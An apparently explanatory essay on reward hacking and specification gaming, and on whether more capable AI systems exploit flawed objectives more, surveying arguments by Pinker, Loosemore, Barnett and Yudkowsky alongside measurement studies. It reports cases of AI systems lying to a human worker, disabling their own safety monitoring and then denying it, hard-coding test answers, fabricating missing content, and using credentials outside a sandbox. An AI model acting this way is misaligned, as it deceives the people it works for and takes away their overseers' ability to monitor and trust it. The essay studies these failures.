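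A model's written reasoning is often better evidence than what it tells other people. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote, in reasoning the worker couldn't see, that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The reasoning shows that this falsehood was deliberate.

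The same case shows why reviewers need the rest of the record. Early press reports presented it as a machine spontaneously hiring a human. The model itself chose to lie, but the full report showed that most of the plan came from the researchers, who had suggested hiring a worker, provided the account and operated the website on the model's behalf.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Dharna and colleagues point out that a neural network can do calculations that never appear in its output, and they consider it an open question whether written reasoning can be trusted. Such reasoning is most useful as a source of explanations to test, as with the model that mistook an interruption square for an object to collect.

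An AI judge can give too much weight to a system's account of its own work. In one project, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required, so that the researchers could collect puzzles covering every combination of skills. The first model began to add comments that described simple scripts as using sophisticated techniques, and the second copied these descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

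In two more recent cases, even the developer could not settle the question. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described incidents in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation, but that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that an agent tries too hard to finish its task.

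Several explanations fit this behaviour. The agent might have misread how much an instruction allowed, which would be an error. It might have understood that nobody wanted the monitoring weakened and done it anyway because this helped with the task. It might also have had its own reason to avoid being watched. We can't tell which is right from the false denial, because an agent can deny something to conceal it or because it has lost track of what it did. "Benign" is also too mild a word for any of these, since weaker monitoring is a harmful side effect even if the agent intended no harm.

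*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of how people test AI models, argues that symptoms alone cannot identify which kind of failure has occurred, and that researchers need evidence of the mechanism. In the monitoring cases, researchers could rerun the same tasks with small changes. Over-persistence becomes a more likely explanation if the agent leaves the monitoring alone whenever the monitoring doesn't interfere with the task. It looks like a poor explanation if the agent weakens the monitoring even when doing so doesn't help with the task. Neither result would be conclusive, since an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

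### What a proof settles

Checking is strongest in mathematics. Proof-checking programs such as Lean verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, however the system came up with the proof.

NIST, the US standards institute, says that the scoring functions in AI tests must both capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. A proof checker is very hard to game, but it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the question people meant to ask.

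In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, on problem 124 in a well-known list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle found a proof, and Lean verified it. Enthusiasts celebrated the solution of a problem that had been open for decades. Terence Tao then explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, two of which left out a key condition. Aristotle had proved the easier version without that condition, which follows from a known result.

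One example of the problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, 4 and 7. In the easier version you may use the number 1, which is the zeroth power of each base, once for each of them. The available numbers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. The three 1s make every whole number up to 3.
2. Let x be the next number on the list. For any base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
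3. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the smaller powers therefore add up to at least (x − 1) × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1.
4. So if the smaller powers already make every whole number up to their total, adding x leaves no gap. The same is true of the next number, and of every one after that.

The harder version doesn't allow the number 1. The first step then fails, and the rest of the argument has nothing to build on.

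Aristotle's proof is correct, and it settled the question as Erdős had worded it in two of his papers. The system had neither made an error nor cheated. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed the missing condition, because the statement makes sense without it. To find the discrepancy, people had to compare the statement with what Erdős had written elsewhere. That is manageable for a problem a few lines long, but much harder when the formal statement describes how a large piece of software should behave. Such a statement may run to many pages, and a condition missing from any of them could let a faulty program pass.

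## Arguments about whether more capable systems should backfire less

Some writers expect backfires to become rarer as AI systems improve, because a capable enough system would check whether a request had left something out. A human assistant might have done the same on noticing that one of Erdős's problems had an oddly easy solution, by asking him whether he had forgotten a condition. Others expect more backfires, because a more capable system is better at finding gaps in what people asked for.

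### Too clever to misunderstand

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a well-known version of the optimistic case in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He considers stories in which an AI pursues the goal people give it literally and disastrously, such as by flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, or putting everyone on a dopamine drip to maximise happiness. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In his view, intelligence includes choosing actions that balance conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, for example that "Kill the light" is not a request to shoot it.

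Pinker adds that people clever enough to build such a system would not give it control of everything without testing it. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system obsessed with paper clips and oblivious to everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would give it power.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, tries to show that the stories are contradictory. His Maverick Nanny is an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure, and it settles on the dopamine drip. Its programmers object that the plan violates their intentions and must result from a design error. The AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be off and it has to cut its searches short, but it carries on anyway. Loosemore calls the assumption behind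 this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and argues that no intelligent system could follow the doctrine while knowing that its own reasoning was fallible.

He also blames an old-fashioned picture of AI, in which a system reasons logically from a few explicit goals. He prefers designs that choose an action by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly worded goal can determine what the system does. He points out that nobody had built a human-level system of the logical kind, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all examples of the other kind. This part of his argument holds up fairly well, because today's language models are neural networks and nobody writes out their goals as logical statements. However, a neural network also controlled the Lego arm that flipped the brick.

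*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) bases a later version of the optimistic case on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which people could try for themselves. Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally did what he intended and not just what he literally asked. He adds that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and say which were which. Barnett argues that some earlier writers had expected this to be hard. In 2017 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at such tasks.

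He was careful not to claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. Barnett goes a little further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepts that the model's apparent ethics could be fake, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises to new situations, as a person's usually would. He doesn't think this settles what smarter-than-human systems will do.

### Knowing what people meant without aiming at it

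Pinker's opponents reply that an AI could understand exactly what people meant and still do something else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants to give an AI the final goal of promoting happiness. He warns of "perverse instantiation", in which the AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. An AI whose goal is to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their facial muscles. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on such failures, raises the objection that an AI this clever would know what people had meant. The summary answers that it would know, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what the programmers meant.

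Pinker accepts the premise this reply depends on. Earlier in the same article, he argues that a clever machine need not have the goal of taking over the world, because "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". By the same reasoning, it need not have the goal of doing what its user meant. The ability to interpret an instruction may well be part of intelligence, as he says, but the motive to act on that interpretation is a separate goal.

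This also answers Loosemore. The Maverick Nanny doesn't have to believe it is infallible. It can agree that its programmers wanted something else and made a mistake when they wrote its goal. If the goal is pleasure and the drip produces the most pleasure, neither admission gives it a reason to stop. The AI contradicts itself only if it also aims to do what its programmers intended, which is the point in dispute. People, too, can know what was intended without wanting it. Barnett quotes a MIRI document pointing out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly turn against contraception.

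Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so you set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule rules out one way of getting her away from the building but leaves others that no human rescuer would consider.

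Language models seem to refute Yudkowsky's argument about wishes if it means that machines cannot grasp what a wish leaves unsaid. Yudkowsky rejects that reading in a preface from May 2024. The Outcome Pump in his example is not an AI, and he says he was describing how much has to go into an AI's goals, not what an AI would be able to understand or predict.

His colleague Rob Bensinger summarised the point as "The genie knows, but doesn't care." In the passage Barnett quotes, Bensinger argues that programmers have to write an AI's goal before they fully understand human values. The AI may later become clever enough to see what they got wrong, but by then it is already pursuing the faulty goal and has no reason to replace it.

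### Can training close the gap?

Language models have weakened the argument about timing. They learn a great deal from human writing about what people mean before developers train them as assistants, so developers can use that understanding when they set the goal. A common method trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its predictions to reward the assistant. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay pointed out that the second model can start as a copy of the language model, with all its knowledge. People can also state the objective in ordinary language and ask for what they would want, without translating it into distances from a building. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who conceded that they had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

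Critics in that discussion replied that knowledge of human values is easy to consult. A very short program could phone a random number and ask whoever answered what was good, they argued, but nobody thinks this would make a powerful AI safe. Optimists objected that a stranger would lack context and couldn't keep up, whereas a language model built into the system could follow every step. A built-in model would solve the problems of speed and context, but the system would still need the goal of following its advice.

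An older exchange between Loosemore and Yudkowsky shows why the details of training matter. Loosemore proposed adding code that compares an AI's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI whose goal was to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI instructed to consult its programmers first would do this without consulting them.

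The two sides seem to have had different designs in mind. Rewiring the programmers without asking would break the rules of a system that needs permission to act, but it would be one way for a system that maximises a satisfaction score to raise that score. Training on human approval is closer to the second design, and it has already produced a much milder version of the problem, in which a robot hand learned to look as if it was holding an object.

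Some optimists think AI systems can be safe without having perfect human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* recommends building systems that follow instructions safely, for which the most important motivation is to reject options for rogue behaviour. Such a system could have somewhat odd values and still be safe. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that an AI that is trying to learn human values, and starts out close enough to them, should correct its remaining mistakes. This argument depends heavily on how close the AI needs to be at the start.

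Vojta Kovarik, a participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay, suggested reframing the disagreement. He was willing to say that current language models care about people's preferences, but argued that the important question is whether powerful systems will care robustly. For him, that meant having no conflicting goals, generalising correctly to new cases, and continuing to behave well under much stronger optimisation.

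Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour is mixed by this standard. It stopped using the airline loopholes once the policy explained its purpose, but kept cheating at some impossible coding tasks even when the prompt plainly told it not to.

### What a better optimiser can find

A system that doesn't reliably aim at what people meant may become more dangerous as it improves. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the one its designers intended. A poorer algorithm would miss that solution and produce something closer to what they wanted, much as a narrower search protected the delivery company from the plan to falsify its records. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that researchers' ability to specify tasks has to keep up with agents' ability to find new solutions.

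This is a convincing account of what a system can find, but it doesn't show that the system will use exploits more often, because a more capable system also gets better at the honest solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes hacking partly to the effort that different solutions take. A score reduces many human concerns to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same reward, and training favours whichever takes less effort to produce. The survey offers this as part of an explanation of why hacking gets worse as models get smarter. But the same reasoning suggests that the advantage of hacking shrinks as the honest solution gets easier, just as a pupil who finds algebra easy saves little effort by copying.

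Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which skill seems to have removed the incentive to cheat. Researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into increasingly useful tools. An agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory too early. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. An agent that started from a general model of human play got stuck doing this and failed to learn the steps needed to make a pickaxe.

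Another agent avoided this trap. It started from a model that had specialised in the first few minutes of human games, when players make basic tools. The researchers think that it already knew how to craft properly and could go on to earn larger rewards for better items, which would make a fake crafting table a poor choice. Skill helped here because the larger rewards required real tools. If the same trick had worked for a diamond, a more skilful agent would have had no reason to avoid it.

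### Do foundation models amplify old failures?

Dharna and colleagues expect more capable systems to produce worse exploits. They claim that foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, "supercharge" existing failures by giving the optimiser a sophisticated understanding of norms and expectations that it can exploit.

Their evidence is six anecdotes, including the Minecraft one, which vary in how well they support the claim. The NetHack agent's hallucination trick supports it best, because earlier algorithms had not found it in the same game. The model that attached flattering comments to simple puzzles did exploit an understanding of language. In another case, researchers searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and used a second model to score the answers. The search found strange prompts that led the second model to label safe answers as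 unsafe. This resembles earlier exploits of faulty scorers and doesn't show that such exploits have become worse.

In the strangest anecdote, a team at OpenAI accidentally trained an early GPT model too hard to write positive text, and it steered every story towards a wedding party. In at least one case it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This took no sophisticated understanding of norms, but it shows that a model's general knowledge may matter little once training rewards something narrower. The model had learned from a huge range of human writing, but the reward was for positive sentiment. In the remaining anecdote, Claude 3 Opus remarked that an odd sentence about pizza might be a test. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that this involved no exploit.

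Even six perfect examples could not show that foundation models hack their rewards more often than older systems, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing strange happened. Suppose reward hacking occurs in 2 per cent of 1,000 projects that use older methods and in 1 per cent of 10,000 projects that use foundation models. Researchers could then collect 20 stories about the older systems and 100 about the newer ones, although the newer ones hacked half as often. The anecdotes do show that a system with a good deal of common sense can still exploit its objective, which refutes the most confident version of Pinker's argument.

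### Four effects of capability

Part of the disagreement arises because greater capability changes several things at once.

| Effect of greater capability | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fewer blunders | Fewer errors, but also fewer failed attempts at an exploit |
| Better reading of intent | Fewer backfires, provided that the system aims at what people meant |
| More reachable exploits | More backfires, if the objective is flawed and the system uses what it finds |
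| More delegated power | More tasks, and more harm when one of them backfires |

Pinker treats backfires as blunders, so he expects them to disappear as systems become smarter. But a backfire can also happen because a system competently pursues a bad objective. Making fewer blunders will not prevent that kind of backfire, and may make the system more likely to achieve that objective.

Better reading of intent helps, within limits. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, gives the example of a vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets ham and cheese. Even a very capable assistant can't infer a preference it has no evidence of, though a good one might think to ask. Wolf-Brenner also warns against treating every method that designers didn't have in mind as a violation of their intentions, because AlphaGo's Move 37 would then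 count as one. A system that reads intent well therefore has to recognise which surprises people would welcome.

The effects of reading intent and finding exploits pull against each other. For tasks with a flawed objective, a rough formula is:

chance of gaming = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using it once found

Suppose a weak system finds an exploit in 20 per cent of tasks and uses half of those it finds, so it games 10 per cent of tasks. A stronger system finds exploits in 60 per cent of tasks. If better training means it uses only a tenth of them, the rate falls to 6 per cent, but if it uses a quarter, the rate rises to 15 per cent. Krakovna and colleagues mainly discuss how often systems find exploits, and Barnett mainly discusses how often systems use the ones they find, so both could be right about the part they discuss.

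Total harm can rise even when the rate of backfires falls, because a more capable system may be given more work and more access. Suppose a company gives a weak agent 100 small jobs a month, and 5 per cent of them backfire at an average cost of £200, or £1,000 a month in total. A better agent backfires in only 1 per cent of jobs, so the company gives it 5,000 jobs a month and access to more important systems, where the average backfire costs £500. The monthly cost is now £25,000, although the cost per job has halved from £10 to £5. The company may have made a sensible decision, because it also gets far more work done, but the people who pay for the backfires may not be the ones who benefit.

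Pinker expects this effect to stay under control because engineers test a technology before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. Dharna and colleagues are more cautious and warn against giving automated systems full control if they can't be deployed safely. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal counts against Pinker's argument because it happened during internal training and evaluation, so the agent had enough access to cause harm before anyone had finished testing it.

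### What each side predicts

If Pinker and Loosemore are right, specification gaming should decline as systems get better at working out what people mean, without special effort to make them care about it. The most direct evidence against this view would be a model that correctly describes what its user wanted, recognises that its plan does something else, and carries out the plan anyway.

Barnett's view allows for some failures of that kind, but it predicts that models trained on human preferences will usually do what people ordinarily intend, and that telling such a model the purpose of a task should prevent most of the remaining gaming. If newer models ignored a plainly stated purpose as often as older ones did, that would be evidence against his view.

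If Krakovna and colleagues are right, a better optimiser will find exploits that a weaker one misses when both have the same flawed objective. A fair test must also keep the rest of the training the same. Developers often improve a model's capability and its training against cheating at the same time, so a lower rate of cheating in a newer model doesn't show that capability caused the improvement. Comparing models at different points in one training run, or models of different sizes trained the same way, would be more informative.

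Yudkowsky's argument is harder to test because it mainly concerns systems far more capable than people. He can accept that today's models usually behave well and still expect their successors not to. By contrast, Kovarik said he would change his mind if users could not trick language models into breaking their rules, even without separate filters on the models' inputs and outputs.

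## What measurements show about capability and backfires

Researchers can test whether better optimisers backfire more by giving weaker and stronger systems the same flawed objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine faulty rewards, using simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different abilities on each faulty reward, then compared the agents' scores on it with their scores on the true reward.

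Their main measure of ability was the size of an agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, because the agents switched to a different strategy once their networks passed a certain size. One faulty traffic reward replaced journey time with average speed. Small networks slowed the motorway traffic slightly so that a car could join from the slip road. Larger ones stopped the car from joining at all, and a researcher who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning of this. Laidlaw and colleagues later studied the same exploit in a similar simulator.

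The kind of fault mattered. Four of the rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and larger networks did worse on only one of these. The other five measured something other than what people wanted, or measured it in only part of the road network, and larger networks did worse on four of them. Riverraid was the exception. The faulty reward there was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and picked up points along the way, so the faulty reward did no harm. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing a shot.)

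Pan and colleagues also tried other measures of ability, including longer training and finer control over the cars. The results were mostly similar, but not always on the same rewards. With another Riverraid reward, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

The researchers expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless people took countermeasures. Their results support this for agents like theirs, which learned only from the reward and the simulator. A larger network could find more exploits, but it could not get better at working out what people wanted. Language models can get better at this, so the result may not carry over to them.

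### Optimising against a learned scorer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can rely on a scorer trained to predict which answers people prefer. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a large scoring model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller scorers on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model to get high scores from a small scorer and used the large one to check the results.

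The simplest method they tried is called best-of-n. The language model writes n answers, and the scorer picks its favourite. As n increased, the true score first rose and then fell, and this formula fitted the results well:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α reflects how much the scorer helps at first, and β how quickly its mistakes outweigh that help. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score is 0.8 when d is 1, peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and returns to 0 when d is 5. The peak is always at d = α ÷ (2β).

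For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d × (α − β × log d). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than a fit to results they had already seen.

Gao and colleagues also varied the sizes of the scorer and the language model separately. Larger scorers led to higher true scores. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to over-optimisation. The true score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between the scorer's score and the true score was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that a larger model always exploits a scorer more, but they compared only two sizes, and at equal values of d. A developer who optimised the larger model harder could still push it past the peak.

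*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate scorer. Smaller models trained with those methods relied more on simple features such as answer length.

More human judgements make a scorer safer to optimise, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the amount of optimisation, K, which is d²:

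largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of K and log M)

Once K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Raising M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but increases the largest possible gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people.

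### Where stronger models gamed less

Language-model agents now write whole programs, and the people who ask for them often check only whether the tests pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 written specifications, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group some results, while a hidden test did both in a single query. The specification already required the combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as:

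gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to pass more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between the two pass rates, but even the strongest models had some gap. One exception to the trend was Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, which had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points.

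Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores didn't come from cheating. The most common fault was a program whose features worked separately but couldn't share information. One database passed 100 per cent of the visible tests and 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate. It is often closer to an error than to specification gaming, since the agent may have tried to build the whole database and lacked the skill. To that extent, the smaller gaps of stronger models show that they write better software rather than that they game specifications less.

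In the clearest case of cheating, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. A more skilful agent might have written a better compiler, but the search program would still have selected the table unless that compiler passed more than 97 per cent of the visible tests.

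The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length predicted the gap only roughly. People give stronger agents longer jobs, so a model that does better than its predecessor on a small program may still do worse on the large one that its owner now trusts it with.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied both model size and reward quality. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse it as unsafe. The crudest reward depended only on the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also depended on whether the reply contained keywords from a reference answer. A third added points for mentioning details of the image, again by matching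 keywords. A much larger version of Qwen3-VL then judged which replies were reward hacking.

| Parameters | Form of reply only | Reference answer added | Image keywords added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but the choice of reward mattered at least as much as size. The 4-billion-parameter model hacked less with the reference answer in its reward than the 32-billion-parameter model did without it. Adding image keywords to the reward increased hacking at every size, because a model could earn those points by naming objects without using the image properly.

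Even at 32 billion parameters, training on the crudest reward did more harm than good. The judge rated the model's reply worse after reinforcement learning than before it in 54.9 per cent of cases. The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test with an extreme reward scheme, which rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else, this rate fell from 67.2 to 45.5 per cent between 2 and 8 billion parameters under one algorithm but stayed at 67 or 68 per cent under another.

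### Where training and scale led to more gaming

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers and users didn't want. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a model had to complete several written tasks, but one of the task files was empty, and the program that graded the answers checked only their format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

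The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the later model was the earlier one after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. This is close to the fair test of capability, because both models share most of their earlier training. The later model gamed more in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10 per cent would rise to between 13.2 and 27 per cent. The increase was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning.

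The pattern across tasks suggests that the increase in gaming may come from how the models were trained rather than from their skill at reasoning. Gaming rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, and the models' reinforcement learning included many coding problems. The models may have been rewarded for cheating on some of those problems and then continued to cheat in other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see the training records, so they couldn't separate this effect from that of reasoning itself.

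All six finished models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. Every model also gamed less with more effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no written reasoning as with any amount of it. Longer reasoning is therefore at most a weak cause of gaming.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that larger models exploited known loopholes in tests more often. They rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests for programming problems. A program could cheat by, for example, returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the incomplete set but less than 10 per cent of the full set. At the end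 of training, hacks made up 8 per cent of attempts by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion.

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold. Three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady increase, but the smallest model clearly behaved differently. It also had little of the understanding needed for the exploit. The researchers showed each model finished programs and asked whether they solved the task, whether a limited test would accept them, and how any mismatch arose. The smallest model could rarely answer all three questions about a hack, while the larger ones usually could. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this understanding appeared about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent.

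The 14-billion-parameter model's written reasoning also changed during training. When the model first used the trick with the false object, its reasoning treated the answer as correct. Later reasoning contained the words "this is not solving the problem" but predicted that the tests would accept the answer, and the model submitted it. This later behaviour is the hardest to explain with Pinker's argument, because the reasoning described the task correctly and identified the program as a failure. The behaviour is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because training had rewarded this one for such answers over many steps.

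The effects of that training were hard to remove. When the researchers switched the 14-billion-parameter model to a reward based on the full tests, its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent. But the model retained what it had learned about the exploits, and when the incomplete tests returned, it was hacking frequently again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

### Why the results differ

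These studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What "more capable" meant | What counted as gaming | With more capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Mainly a larger network | Less true reward | Often worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | A higher score on a knowledge test | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Usually better |
| Yao and colleagues | A larger model | A larger model's verdict | Better with each main reward |
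| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Using a known loophole | Worse |
| Beigi and colleagues | A larger model | Passing faulty tests but almost none of the full ones | Worse |

Models that are larger, score higher on tests or have had more reinforcement learning may all be more capable, but for different reasons. Extra size lets a model learn both more useful knowledge and more exploits. Reinforcement learning can also reward exploits directly, so a rise in gaming after such training may be due more to those rewards than to greater capability.

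The sharpest disagreement is between the two studies that varied model size, probably because their exploits differed in difficulty. In the image task, a model could hack the crudest reward by refusing to answer, which even the smallest model can do. In the programming task, it had to write code that interfered with the tests, which the smallest model seldom managed. A weak model can therefore look honest because it lacks the skill to cheat. Similarly, in the setting with the empty file, some models couldn't get far enough to cheat until they had been through reinforcement learning.

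If this is right, gaming on a single task could rise as systems become capable enough to find the exploit, then fall once honest work becomes easy enough to earn the same reward. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies followed one task through both stages. It does fit the rough formula that the chance of gaming equals the chance of finding an exploit times the chance of using it.

The definition of gaming can also change whether a single program counts as gaming. The database that passed all the visible tests and 35 per cent of the hidden ones had a gap of 65 percentage points, one of the more serious cases in the *SpecBench* study. Beigi and colleagues would have called it a narrow but honest solution rather than a hack, because it passed more than 10 per cent of the full tests. The fake compiler would count as gaming under both rules. A trend can depend on such choices too,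 just as the link between model size and incoherence depended on whether researchers divided by the number of errors.

For these reasons, averaging the rates would not show how often AI systems game their objectives overall. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban declined to calculate a combined effect across incompatible outcomes. They also warn that striking incidents from particular tests are not estimates of how common the behaviour is. The 18.3 per cent for the largest image model and the 65 per cent for the largest programming model come from tests with different denominators and judges, and with deliberately faulty rewards, so their average would not describe any real system.

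Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which grades the quality of 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rate the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", which is a judgement about the evidence rather than a probability. Two studies had consistent results, but the rates of reward hacking were low, and no study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. The newer experiments compare models better, but most still use tasks built to contain a loophole.

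### Successive models from one developer

A developer that gives the same test to each new model avoids some of these problems, because the exploit and the scoring stay the same. Anthropic has done this with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is meant to keep an agent away from other systems. According to Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, three of its models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox at these rates:

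| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newest model got better at finding software vulnerabilities and escaped its sandbox less often.

Capability rose over the same period, so more capable models don't necessarily break out of sandboxes more often. Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, met or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. Opus 5.5 then matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, according to Anthropic's system card. The evaluation group METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude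 Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

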